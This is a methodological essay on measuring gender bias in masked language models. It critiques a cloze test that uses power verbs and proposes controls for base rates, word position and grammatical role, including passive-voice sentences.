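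With those margins, the changes from the power verbs to the unpleasant ones could all be due to the group's choice of ten verbs. BERT's agent score falls by 0.09, RoBERTa's rises by 0.16 and Megatron's by 0.04. RoBERTa's lead over BERT on the unpleasant verbs may be more solid, because both models filled blanks around the same ten verbs. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's for each verb would remove the variation they share, and would take only a few minutes with the individual results.

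Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they treat the verbs as independent random draws. The researchers picked the ten verbs by hand, and "beat", "slap" and "assault" overlap in meaning. The study also used only one template and, as far as the paper indicates, one trained copy of each model. Testing more verbs would make the average for that template more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a different template, such as "The [MASK] guided the woman", would give the same result.

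Some more recent work on gender bias reports the missing statistics. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measured how often language models attribute a stereotypically masculine or feminine phrase to the opposite gender, with a standard error and a significance test for each model, based on 40 phrases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 switched the gender of masculine phrases significantly more often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 switched feminine phrases significantly more often. Models can differ even in the direction of a bias, so readers need to know which differences are larger than chance would produce, and the 2023 table doesn't give enough information to tell.

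### The missing contrast set

Dutta and colleagues conclude that men are much more likely than women to be the agent when the other person is of the opposite gender and the verb gives the agent more power. This is a fair description of the scores, but it doesn't show that the gap depends on power, because the group reported no results for verbs that favour the theme or neither side. The gap might be just as large for those verbs.

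Verbs may lean male even without a power relation. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured how strongly 12 language models associate tens of thousands of words with men or women. The 6,198 verbs leaned male in all 12 models, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.26). Nouns for physical things leaned female. These associations take no account of who acts on whom, so they can't be compared directly with the agent score. But they suggest that a study restricted to power verbs could find a male lean that most other verbs share.

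*Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) has examples closer to the cloze test. It compared "he" with "she" as the next word after openings such as "The [profession] slept because". Averaged over a list of professions, "he" was 1.9 times as probable as "she" after "slept because", 1.5 times after "cried because" and 4.0 times after "drove because". However, the professions have gender associations of their own, and averaging ratios exaggerates the gap. For example, if "he" is four times as probable as "she" for one profession and a quarter as probable for another, the average ratio is above 2. The figures suggest that "he" can be more probable than "she" with many kinds of verbs, including verbs such as "slept" and "cried" that don't involve authority over anyone.

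The comparison would take little work. An investigator could download the workers' annotations from the University of Washington's *Power and Agency in films* page. Roughly 480 verbs fall outside the power list, of which about half favour the theme and half favour neither side. The investigator would put "honor", "need" and "dread", along with "love", "fight" and "marry", into the same four sentences and calculate the same scores.

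If the agent score for verbs that favour the theme were also about 0.32, the gap would not depend on power, and the models would give "man" more probability as the one who acts in either case. If the score were near zero, the gap would depend on power or on something that usually accompanies it. A negative score would mean that "woman" is the more probable agent for verbs such as "need" and "honour", which is hard to explain by a general preference for "man". A score in between, say 0.20, would suggest that most of the gap appears whatever the verb and the remaining 0.12 is associated with power. If gaps again have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 230 verbs in each group would be enough to measure the difference between their scores to within about 0.04.

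"Marry" would be especially useful because the two test sentences describe the same event. If a man marries a woman, she also marries him. A gap for this verb could reflect how people phrase weddings or how common the two words are, but not who has authority over whom.

Power verbs also differ from other verbs in agency, meaning how active and decisive the agent seems. Sap and colleagues labelled power and agency separately. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) combined the two kinds of label and reported a 64 percent overlap between the verbs that signal power and those that signal agency. A simple contrast between powerful and powerless verbs would therefore also compare active verbs with passive ones. "Fight" could help to separate power from agency, because the workers' instructions list it as a verb of similar authority and Neugarten cites it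 as one that raises agency. If verbs like "fight" had gaps as large as verbs like "defeat", agency would explain the gaps better than power.

Differences in abstractness also complicate comparisons between groups of verbs. Guilbeault and Desikan examined 35 areas of meaning, and in 33 of them the most abstract words leaned more male than the most concrete ones. "Overrule" is more abstract than "feed" or "hug", so investigators should match the groups of verbs for abstractness, and preferably also for frequency.

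Errors in the labels would make any effect of power look smaller. If a fifth of the verbs in each of two groups belonged in the other, the measured difference would be 60 percent of the true one. So finding no difference would be weak evidence against an effect of power, unless the researcher kept only the verbs on which all three workers agreed.

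## Separating the verb's effect from the base rates of "man" and "woman"

A model can have a positive agent score even if it associates none of the verbs with either gender. It only has to give "man" a higher probability than "woman" in the subject position, whatever the verb. This difference in base rates would still mean that the model treats men and women differently, but it would not be evidence that the model associates guiding, inspiring or power with either gender.

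### Four parts of a completion probability

Suppose, for illustration, that the raw score of each word is the sum of three parts. After softmax, the logarithm of the word's probability is

log P(w) = base(w) + pair(w) + verb(w) − log Z

Here base(w) is the word's base rate in that position, on a log scale. The term pair(w) is a bonus that applies when the word's gender is the opposite of the other person's, and verb(w) is the word's association with the verb in that role. Log Z is the normalising term, where Z is the sum in the softmax formula.

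For the agent, the test compares "man" in "A [MASK] guides a woman" (sentence 1) with "woman" in "A [MASK] guides a man" (sentence 2). Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives

log P₁(man) − log P₂(woman) = [base(man) − base(woman)] + [pair(man) − pair(woman)] + [verb(man) − verb(woman)] − [log Z₁ − log Z₂]

The main advantage of swapping "man" and "woman" is that the pairing bonus cancels within its bracket if it is the same size for both genders. The base rates don't cancel, and neither do the normalising terms, because they come from different sentences. Z₁ includes "man" with the bonus and "woman" without it, and Z₂ includes the reverse.

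In the example below, "guide" has no association with either gender. The weights, all invented, are the exponentials of the raw scores, so the parts multiply instead of adding. "Man" has a base weight of 2.5, "woman" has 1, all other words together have 1, and the pairing bonus doubles a word's weight.

| Sentence | "man" | "woman" | All other words | Total | Probability used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
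| A [MASK] guides a woman | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | "man": 5/7 = 0.71 |
| A [MASK] guides a man | 2.5 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 | 5.5 | "woman": 2/5.5 = 0.36 |

These are the two probabilities that Dutta and colleagues published for BERT and "guide". On the logarithmic scale, the base rates add 0.92 to the gap and the normalising terms subtract 0.24, which leaves 0.68. The published probabilities are therefore compatible with a verb that has no gender association, and equally with identical base rates and a strong association between guiding and men, because the factor of 2.5 could come from the verb instead.

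With the same base rates and bonus, reproducing the published probabilities of 0.20 and 0.16 for "inspire" requires the verb to roughly double the weight of "woman" and the other words to have a weight of about 18. "Inspire" would then lean towards women even though its gap is positive. If "inspire" were the neutral verb instead, "guide" would lean towards men. We can't tell from these probabilities which verb is neutral, but "guide" leans more male than "inspire" in both cases. Comparing verbs with each other is safer than comparing a verb's gap with zero, since all verbs share the base rates.

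Real scores may not split this neatly, since "marry", for instance, presumably makes the pairing bonus larger. Under this decomposition, though, the gap would be zero if the base rates, bonuses and verb associations were equal for both genders and the other words fitted both sentences equally well, because the normalising terms would then be equal too. A gap is therefore evidence of some inequality, but it doesn't identify which of these factors is unequal.

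*Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction in testing which pronouns a model chooses for people in various occupations. "Skew" is a general preference for one gender's pronouns, and "stereotype" is a tendency to match pronouns to the gender usually associated with the job. By these definitions, a program that called everyone "he" would have high skew but no stereotype. In the agent score, a male base rate is skew and a male verb association is closer to stereotype. Someone worried about a model that overlooks women may care about both, but only the verb association supports a claim about power verbs.

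### Where a male base rate could come from

One source is word frequency. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted gendered words in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. "Man" occurs 443,881 times and "woman" 236,954 times, a ratio of 1.87. The ratio for "he" and "she" is 3.4, but "girl" is slightly more common than "boy". If 1.87 replaces the invented 2.5 in the example above, the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.41, and the gap is 0.24, three quarters of BERT's average agent score of 0.32. The pairing bonus and the weight for other words are still invented, so the calculation shows only that an ordinary imbalance in frequency could produce a large gap.

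Valentini and colleagues tested whether word frequency alone could make word embeddings look biased. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context, and trained embeddings on the result. Common words still leaned male on the usual distance-based score. A score based on how often words occur together did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

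A masked model trained on the shuffled text could do little better than predict each word in proportion to its overall frequency. "Man" would be 1.87 times as probable as "woman" in any blank, but both probabilities would be far below 0.001, and the agent score would round to zero. So overall frequency alone can't produce the published scores. The sentence must also make "man" and "woman" plausible answers before the difference between their probabilities can be large.

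Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, tried something similar on trained models. They took 1,508 pairs of sentences about advantaged and disadvantaged groups, covering race, religion, gender and six other categories, and hid every word so that nothing could suggest a stereotype. RoBERTa still scored the sentence about the advantaged group higher in about 64 percent of pairs, and BERT did so in about 53 percent. They attribute this to words for advantaged groups being more common in the kind of text used to train these models. On the power verbs, however, RoBERTa and BERT have nearly equal agent scores, 0.33 and 0.32. RoBERTa's score should be clearly higher if frequency mattered as much for "man" and "woman".

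English also uses "man" for people in general. "A man reaps what he sows" applies to everyone, and it puts "a man" where the agent sentences have their blank. Sayings also use "a man" as an object ("give a man a fish"), but if it is more common as a subject, the general use would raise the base rate of "man" especially in the agent position. To a human reader, "man" can't mean "person" in "A man guides a woman", because the sentence contrasts a man with a woman. A model could still carry over some of the preference for "man" from sentences about people in general.

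Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether words for people are linked to men beyond this habit. They used embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words of web text to compare 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with lists of words for men and for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.465 standard deviations. The result held when they removed words such as "he" and "man" that can refer to anyone. Frequency doesn't explain it either, since words for men weren't significantly more common in that text. That frequency finding doesn't contradict the Wikipedia counts, because it covers whole lists of words in a different collection.

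They also examined 252 verbs that describe what people do or undergo. These too were closer to words for men, by 0.264 standard deviations. Words for men were about equally close to verbs used more often of men in Wikipedia, such as "kill", and verbs used more often of women, such as "giggle". Words for women were clearly closer to the second group. If masked models have learned the same pattern, "man" has a high base rate with nearly any verb, and the choice of verb mainly changes the probability of "woman". Both explanations of the agent score would then be partly right. But the embeddings don't encode who acts on whom, so they can't show whether the pattern holds for agents and themes separately.

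Some gender associations in language models are not by-products of word frequency. Guilbeault and Desikan found that abstract words lean male, and this hardly changed when they controlled for frequency. For single words, the correlation between maleness and concreteness was −0.085 before the control and −0.091 after it.

### Dividing by a prior

The standard way to remove base rates comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. To measure whether BERT associates programming with men, they proceed as follows:

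1. Give the model "[MASK] is a programmer" and record the probability of "he", called p_target.
2. Hide the occupation as well, giving "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and record the probability of "he" in the first blank, called p_prior.
3. Calculate log(p_target / p_prior), which is positive if "programmer" makes "he" more probable.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the result for "he".

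Suppose, with invented numbers, that "he" has a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.30 in the sentence about the programmer, and that their priors are 0.50 and 0.20. "He" is twice as probable as "she", but the corrected score is log(1.2) − log(1.5), or about −0.22, because "programmer" raises the probability of "she" by half and that of "he" by only a fifth. Dividing by the prior removes the base rate, and the normalising term cancels in step 4 because "he" and "she" compete for the same blank, so only the association with the occupation remains.

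Kurita and colleagues compared their score with the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures how close two sets of words are to two other sets. They applied both to BERT, and obtained these effect sizes:

| Association tested | Embedding test | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| White and Black Americans with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.00 | 0.89* |
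| Men and women with career and family | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Men and women with mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Men and women with science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96* |

An asterisk marks a result significant at the 1 percent level. The embedding test found no significant association, not even between flowers and pleasantness, while the corrected score found all five associations. This is good evidence for using a model's predictions instead of distances between embeddings, but weaker evidence for dividing by the prior, because Kurita and colleagues report no results for uncorrected probabilities. They also used more grammatical sentences and more common words for the corrected score, which may account for some of the improvement.

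The correction doesn't seem to remove every general preference either. With the correction, BERT associated 80.0 percent of positive character traits and 78.9 percent of negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she". Since the preference for "he" is about as common for good traits as for bad ones, it seems to appear whenever a real word replaces the second [MASK].

*Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) found a similar remainder for 20 occupations in which about half of American workers are women. Naming the occupation lowered the log-probability of words for women by 0.35 on average and raised that of words for men by 0.05. This difference of 0.40 multiplies the odds of a word for men over a word for women by about 1.5. The paper concludes that the default worker is male unless the job is typical of women. Another possible explanation is that the double-masked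 sentence is a poor baseline, which would also distort corrected scores for verbs.

### Hiding the verb

Dutta and colleagues didn't correct for base rates, but the method is easy to adapt. The verb takes the place of the occupation, so the priors come from "A [MASK] [MASK] a woman" and "A [MASK] [MASK] a man". The corrected gap for "guide" would be

log [P(man | A [MASK] guides a woman) / P(man | A [MASK] [MASK] a woman)] − log [P(woman | A [MASK] guides a man) / P(woman | A [MASK] [MASK] a man)]

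This removes the base rates and the pairing bonuses in the numerators, even if those bonuses are unequal. It doesn't remove the normalising terms, because "man" and "woman" are now in different sentences. If hiding the verb in the worked example raises the weight of the other words from 1 to 10, the corrected gap is −0.14, even though the verb has no association with either gender.

A better version compares the two words within each sentence. It averages log[P(man)/P(woman)] over both agent sentences and subtracts the same average with the verb hidden. The normalising terms cancel because both words are scored in the same sentence. The pairing bonus also cancels if it is the same size in both sentences, because it raises P(man) in one and P(woman) in the other. In the worked example the result is exactly zero, which is correct.

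The prior itself is harder to fix, because the second blank in "A [MASK] [MASK] a woman" doesn't have to be a verb. "A man and a woman" is a very common phrase, and English speakers usually put the man first, so the prior for "man" could be high for a reason unrelated to who acts. Dividing by it would then shrink the agent gap, perhaps to nothing, and make a real association look like a base rate. Verb length is a smaller problem. Hiding a verb that the tokenizer splits into three pieces takes three [MASK] symbols, so its prior differs from that of a one-piece verb.

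Masked models also give inconsistent probabilities from one pattern of blanks to another. If they were consistent, the prior for "man" would equal the average probability of "man" over all possible fillers of the second blank, weighted by how probable each filler is. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, tested a related requirement. They took 7,431 sets of four alternative word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", and calculated one of RoBERTa's probabilities from seven others. The result differed from the probability RoBERTa actually gave by about 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, which makes one more than twice the other. The gap for "guide" is only 0.68. The correction uses fewer than seven probabilities, so its error is probably smaller than 0.8. Random errors would also shrink in an average over 1,222 verbs, but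 a corrected gap for a single verb would still be hard to trust.

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tried to reduce skew by correcting for each pronoun's prior probability. They measured the priors by hiding the occupations in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because [MASK] was overwhelmed with clients", then divided the pronouns' original probabilities by them. They concluded that the method reduced stereotype but increased skew. This was true for the smaller RoBERTa, where skew rose from 9.2 to 46.6 points as a slight preference for "she" became a strong preference for "he". Dividing by the priors can only have done this if RoBERTa often favoured "she" when the occupations were hidden. But for the smaller BERT, skew fell slightly, from 43.8 to 41.6. Their table also appears to swap the two measures for two retrained versions of BERT. When recalculated from the underlying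 accuracy scores, skew fell in both. The correction failed badly for RoBERTa and did little for the original BERT, which is a reason to report corrected scores next to the raw ones instead of replacing them.

Another approach leaves "man" and "woman" visible and has the model predict the verb. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) similarly keeps the words for the group in place and scores the rest of the sentence, because a name like "John" can be more probable than "Shaniqua" simply by being more common. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) does the same for the same reason. Here, we would compare the probability of "guides" in "A man [MASK] a woman" with its probability in "A woman [MASK] a man". The base rates of "man" and "woman" would then no longer directly affect the score.

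Bayes' rule connects this to the method of Kurita and colleagues. In a consistent model, the factor by which "guides" raises the probability of "man" equals the factor by which "man" raises the probability of "guides", as long as the theme stays the same. Calculating both factors would show how much the inconsistency matters for these sentences. The word "and" would also take a large share of the probability for the blank in "A man [MASK] a woman". An investigator could avoid that by counting only verbs and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

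### What a theme score near zero rules out

Comparing the agent and theme scores may not be enough to rule out base rates. The argument for ruling them out is that if "man" were simply the more probable word, it should be ahead as the theme as well as the agent. On the power verbs the theme scores are only 0.01 to 0.04, which seems too low for base rates to explain agent scores of 0.30 or more.

The argument counts against one simple explanation, that a single base rate raises "man" by the same amount in both positions and has the same effect on the probabilities. It doesn't count against a base rate specific to subjects. If men are often the subjects of English sentences whatever the verb, a model could learn to prefer "man" in the first blank and have no preference in the second. It would then have a large agent score and a theme score near zero without associating men with power verbs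 in particular.

Even if both blanks share a base rate, it might not cancel out when words for things, such as "cart", take most of the probability in the second blank. Kaneko and Bollegala describe the same effect in "The chess player was [MASK]", where many words fit the blank.

The table below uses the same invented base rates and pairing bonus as the worked example, so "man" has the same advantage over "woman" in every row. Only the weight of the other words changes between rows.

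| Weight of other words | P(man), woman as agent | P(woman), man as agent | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.089 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 2.5 |

The difference falls from 0.35 to 0.014, about the size of the published theme scores, while the ratio rises. A model could therefore prefer "man" equally in both positions and still produce the published pattern of scores, if words for objects leave little enough probability for words for people.

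A shared male base rate should be easier to see with the unpleasant verbs, since the usual object of "slap", "threaten" or "assault" is a person. The theme scores of RoBERTa and Megatron are higher than on the power verbs, but BERT's is slightly negative. BERT may have no male base rate for objects, or it may have one that an association between women and being the victim cancels. The theme score adds the two effects together, so a value near zero is consistent with either explanation. With only ten verbs, all three scores could also be partly due to chance.

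Dutta and colleagues could have checked for dilution with numbers they already had. The combined probability of "man" and "woman" in each blank would show how much probability is left for other words. If it were around 0.7 for agents and 0.05 for themes, the difference between the two scores would mostly reflect that grammatical objects are often things rather than people. Dividing each probability by that combined total, or using log ratios within each sentence, would then make the scores for agents and themes comparable.

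## Whether the models register who did what to whom

Dutta and colleagues interpret their scores as findings about agents and themes, which assumes that the models use these roles when they fill the blank. But in all four of their test sentences, the agent comes before the verb and the theme after it. A model that didn't represent who guides whom could therefore produce the same pattern of scores if its base rate favoured "man" only before the verb.

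### Swapping two people in a sentence

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) ran an early test of this on BERT, using 88 sentences from an experiment on human brain responses. The sentences come in pairs, such as one in which a restaurant owner forgot "which customer the waitress had [MASK]" or "which waitress the customer had [MASK]". Both versions use the same words, but "served" fits only when the waitress is the agent. A model that uses the roles should give "served" a higher probability in that version.

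The smaller BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the version where it fit for 75 percent of items, and the larger one did so for 86.4 percent. Guessing would produce 50 percent. When Ettinger counted only differences above 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8 and 43.2 percent. People are far more sensitive to the swap. When they filled in the same blanks, the share who chose the expected verb differed between the two versions by 0.233 on average.

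The threshold of 0.01 probably makes BERT look worse than it is. The test, like the agent score, subtracts one probability from another, so a verb with a probability of 0.008 in the fitting version and 0.001 in the other fails despite being eight times as probable in the fitting version. BERT often gave the expected verbs low probabilities. People's favourite answer was among the top five predictions in only 27.3 percent of sentences for the smaller model and 37.5 percent for the larger one. Some of the failures may therefore come from BERT not predicting the verb at all, rather than from confusing the roles.

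Ettinger also replaced one of the two nouns with a vague word such as "one" or "other". The larger model's top-five accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to about 20 percent, whichever noun was replaced. The smaller model's accuracy hardly changed when the object was replaced, but fell to 22.7 percent when the subject was replaced. The smaller model seems to predict the verb mostly from one noun or the other, without combining them. Given a bear and a girl, it listed verbs like "killed" whichever was the agent, while the larger model listed them only when the bear was. The published table of gender scores labels the model "BERT" without giving a size, so we can't tell which of these models produced the scores.

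Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, used a larger set of such sentences and added two comparisons:

| Change | Items | Plausible version | Implausible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
| Replace one noun | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |
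| Change the verb form | 96 | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |

The test measured how far the verb's log probability fell from the plausible version to the implausible one. In BERT and RoBERTa, the drop was smallest when two nouns were swapped, larger when one noun was replaced, and by far the largest when the verb's form was changed. A model can detect the last two changes without working out any roles, because "readers" seldom occurs near "hired" and "was devouring" seldom follows "meal". A swap keeps all the same words, so the model has to use their order. The gender test also depends on word order, since "A man guides a woman" and "A woman guides a man" contain the same words.

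People's early brain responses are also stronger for a replaced noun than for swapped roles, so weak sensitivity to roles isn't unique to the models. But those brain responses are about equally weak for swapped roles and a changed verb form, whereas the models respond very differently to the two. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have no general procedure for fitting verbs to roles.

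For each layer (one stage of the model's processing), they then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal representation of the verb whether the sentence was plausible. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were right about 70 percent of the time for the larger BERT and between 80 and 90 percent for the larger RoBERTa. On the swapped sentences, accuracy for RoBERTa fell from 90 to 70 percent in the last layers, just before the model makes its prediction. So a model may have information about roles that has only a limited effect on the word it predicts.

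These experiments also require knowledge of the world. A model that hasn't learned what waitresses do can't use the swap, however well it distinguishes the roles. With "guide", both arrangements are plausible, because men and women can both guide people. The swap experiments show how well BERT can use roles when they matter to the answer, but not whether it uses them when choosing between "man" and "woman".

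### Grammatical subjects and agents

The blank in "A [MASK] guides a woman" is the first noun, the grammatical subject and the agent. A preference for "man" there could depend on any of these. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) studied the first two by training classifiers to tell subjects from objects using BERT's representations of the nouns. They then tested the classifiers on sentences with the nouns exchanged, such as "The onion chopped the chef". Classifiers using BERT's later layers correctly labelled "onion" as the subject, even though an onion is usually the thing being chopped.

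To check whether this result depended only on which noun came first, they shuffled the words, moving none more than two places. The classifiers then did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles. This suggests that BERT represents grammatical subjects and objects, not just rough position. The check isn't decisive, because in a clause as short as "The chef chopped the onion", moving words two places can put "onion" before "chef". The experiment also doesn't separate subjects from agents, since the subject of an active verb is usually the agent.

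Passive sentences make it possible to separate a sentence's grammatical form from who did what to whom. Denning and colleagues started with 94 active sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". They compared each with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. About 120 people rated how similar such sentences were, and they rated the passive as closer to the original. In the representations of BERT and three left-to-right models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer. BERT's representation of a whole sentence therefore depends more on its grammatical form than on who saved whom, but the roles might still affect a small part of the representation.

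A second experiment tested whether BERT's representations capture who did what to whom. It used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". A classifier used the representations from BERT's layers to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, including in constructions it hadn't seen in training. It was rarely right more than 60 percent of the time.

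The results were much better for attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word. The classifier was right 79 percent of the time when it used the weights from one of BERT's 144 heads. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the receiver in most of the constructions, active and passive. This is the best direct evidence that BERT registers agents separately from subjects. However, 79 percent is the highest of 144 results, and both people were visible in these sentences, whereas the gender test replaces one of them with a blank.

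Information in an attention head doesn't necessarily affect the model's predictions. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this in the smallest GPT-2, where earlier work had found four heads that link verbs to their subjects. They used openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. Then they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as if only the true subject were present and 0 means it predicts as if only the other noun were. The model still favoured the true subject, so it must have had the information elsewhere too. No one seems to have run this test on BERT's role-tracking head, so its effect on a choice like "man" or "woman" is unknown.

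### "John praised Mary because he"

Research on implicit causality tests verbs, roles and gender in one prediction. After "John praised Mary because", most people expect "she", because they attribute the reason to the person praised, but after "John apologised to Mary because", they expect "he". The gender of the pronoun a model predicts shows which person it refers to. Investigators can also swap the names to distinguish a constant preference for "he" from a preference for the subject.

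Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, used a cloze test: "John praised Mary because [MASK] was a dax." "Dax" is a made-up word, so the reason doesn't favor "he" or "she". They tested 305 verbs, with 200 versions of the sentence for each, and compared the results with how strongly people link each verb to its subject or object. The rank correlation was 0.58 for the smaller BERT and 0.67 for the larger RoBERTa, where 1 means that model and people put the verbs in the same order. Correcting for general preferences, such as one for the object, raised the figures to 0.65 and 0.69.

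BERT needed the correction because without it the model chose the object for almost every verb. One possible cause is that the object is nearer the blank. When Kementchedjhieva and colleagues put the reason first ("Because [MASK] was a dax, John praised Mary"), the subject became the nearer noun. The preference for the object weakened but remained strong in BERT, so distance explains only part of it. BERT's predictions thus combined a large preference for the object, largely unrelated to the verb, and a smaller effect of the verb itself. The agent score could be a similar mixture.

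In *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022) tested GPT-2 on 6,888 sentence openings built from 246 verbs and 14 pairs of nouns such as "man" and "woman", with each pair in both orders. GPT-2 generally favoured the pronoun that people would expect, but it did no better than chance when the verb implied that the subject was the cause and the subject was female, as in "The woman frightened the man because".

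A general preference for "he" doesn't easily explain this. That preference should also have made "she" too rare after openings like "The man praised the woman because", where GPT-2 did better than chance. The statistical analysis found no significant effect of the subject's gender by itself (p = 0.374), but the effect of the verb depended on that gender (p < 0.001). GPT-2 was less likely to follow the verb when that meant making a female subject the cause of an event.

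This resembles the agent gap, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, and the cause of an event isn't always an agent, since a woman can frighten someone without doing anything. Choosing the right pronoun also doesn't require much understanding of the event. Huynh and colleagues asked people to rate how reasonable GPT-2's full explanations were, and only 32 percent of the explanations averaged at least 4 on a five-point scale. One of the worst was that a woman surprised a man "because he was wearing a black suit and a black tie". All the openings were in the active voice, so a model could learn for each verb whether the pronoun should match the earlier or the later noun, without representing roles.

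### A passive control

The existing evidence doesn't settle whether the agent gap depends on position, role or both. For now, "subject gap" is a safer description. Dutta and colleagues did take account of this problem in their court records, where they used software to distinguish active from passive sentences before labelling perpetrators and victims. Their cloze test has no passive sentences, but adding them would be simple:

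1. A woman is guided by a [MASK].
2. A man is guided by a [MASK].
3. A [MASK] is guided by a man.
4. A [MASK] is guided by a woman.

The agent is now at the end, and the theme is the subject. The scores are the same as before apart from the sentences:

Passive agent score = (1/|V|) Σ [P(man | A woman is v by a [MASK]) − P(woman | A man is v by a [MASK])]

Passive theme score = (1/|V|) Σ [P(man | A [MASK] is v by a woman) − P(woman | A [MASK] is v by a man)]

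Here v is the participle, such as "guided". BERT's active scores on the power verbs were 0.32 for the agent and 0.01 for the theme. If position and role each add a fixed amount to the gap, the possible explanations lead to these predictions:

| Source of the gap | Passive agent score | Passive theme score |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Role only | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Equal parts of both | 0.165 | 0.165 |

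If the gap moved to the person being guided, it would come from the subject position. It would then be wrong to call it a preference for male agents, and a high base rate for "man" as a subject would be a good explanation. If the gap stayed with the guide at the end of the sentence, the model would be responding to the role. Even then, the result wouldn't show that power matters, because the gap might be the same for every kind of verb.

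For results in between, the two contributions can be calculated. Let A and T be the active agent and theme scores, and A′ and T′ the passive ones:

Position effect = ½[(A − A′) + (T′ − T)]

Role effect = ½[(A − T′) + (A′ − T)]

For example, passive scores of 0.23 for the agent and 0.10 for the theme would give a position effect of 0.09 and a role effect of 0.22. If the contributions simply add up, A + T should equal A′ + T′, so BERT's passive scores should sum to about 0.33. If the passive scores were 0.05 and 0.03 instead, the passive itself would have changed the predictions, and the results would support neither explanation.

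A model could easily favor words for things in "A woman is guided by a [MASK]", because a woman can be guided by a light, a voice or a star. Such words could lower the passive agent score, just as words for things may lower the active theme score, so investigators should report ratios and combined probabilities here too. Masking the start of the sentence creates a similar problem, since "tour" fits "A [MASK] is guided by a woman".

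Switching to the passive changes both the subject and the first noun, so it can't separate their effects. "It is a woman that a [MASK] guides" separates them because the blank is still the subject and the agent but is now the second noun. Verb pairs such as "lead" and "follow" avoid unusual grammar. The leader is the subject in "A [MASK] leads a woman" and the object in "A woman follows a [MASK]". If "man" were well ahead in both, position would be a poor explanation. There are too few such pairs to replace the passive test, but they would be a useful check on it.

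A limited search found no published version of the gender test with passive sentences. The closest experiment is by Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022), in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* They took active and passive sentences about giving and sending from the *Wall Street Journal* and hid both the thing given and the recipient. For each blank, they compared the total probability of about 30 words for people and animals with that of 30 words for things. In both active and passive sentences, BERT gave higher total probability to words for things in the blank for the thing given, and to words for people and animals in the blank for the recipient, even though the passive moves one of the two to the front. RoBERTa's results were similar.

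They also taught the models two invented words, "thax" for something given and "ricket" for a recipient, using a handful of sentences with "give". Models that had seen the words only in active sentences then had to place them in passive ones. BERT and RoBERTa placed them correctly every time with "give". With "tell", RoBERTa placed "thax" correctly in as few as 15 percent of passive sentences, depending on its training examples. What it learns about roles with one verb therefore doesn't reliably carry over to another, which matters for an average over 1,222 verbs.

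These results are evidence that BERT's predictions don't depend on position alone. But Petty and colleagues didn't hide agents or compare genders. Their task was also easier in one respect, because recipients are usually people and themes are usually things, so a model can tell them apart by the kind of word that fits, whereas "man" and "woman" both fit either role. The missing experiment would need 4,888 short sentences per model, four for each power verb. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Lee and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single ordinary processor in two hours or less.

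## Whether other wordings, scoring rules and models agree

There are many ways to reword "A [MASK] guides a woman" besides making it passive. The verb could be in the past tense, "the" could replace "a", and "husband" and "wife" could replace "man" and "woman". None of these changes affects who guides whom, so a gap that reflects a stable association between men and guiding should persist. Experiments with other bias tests suggest that many gaps don't persist after such changes.

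### Rewording the test sentences

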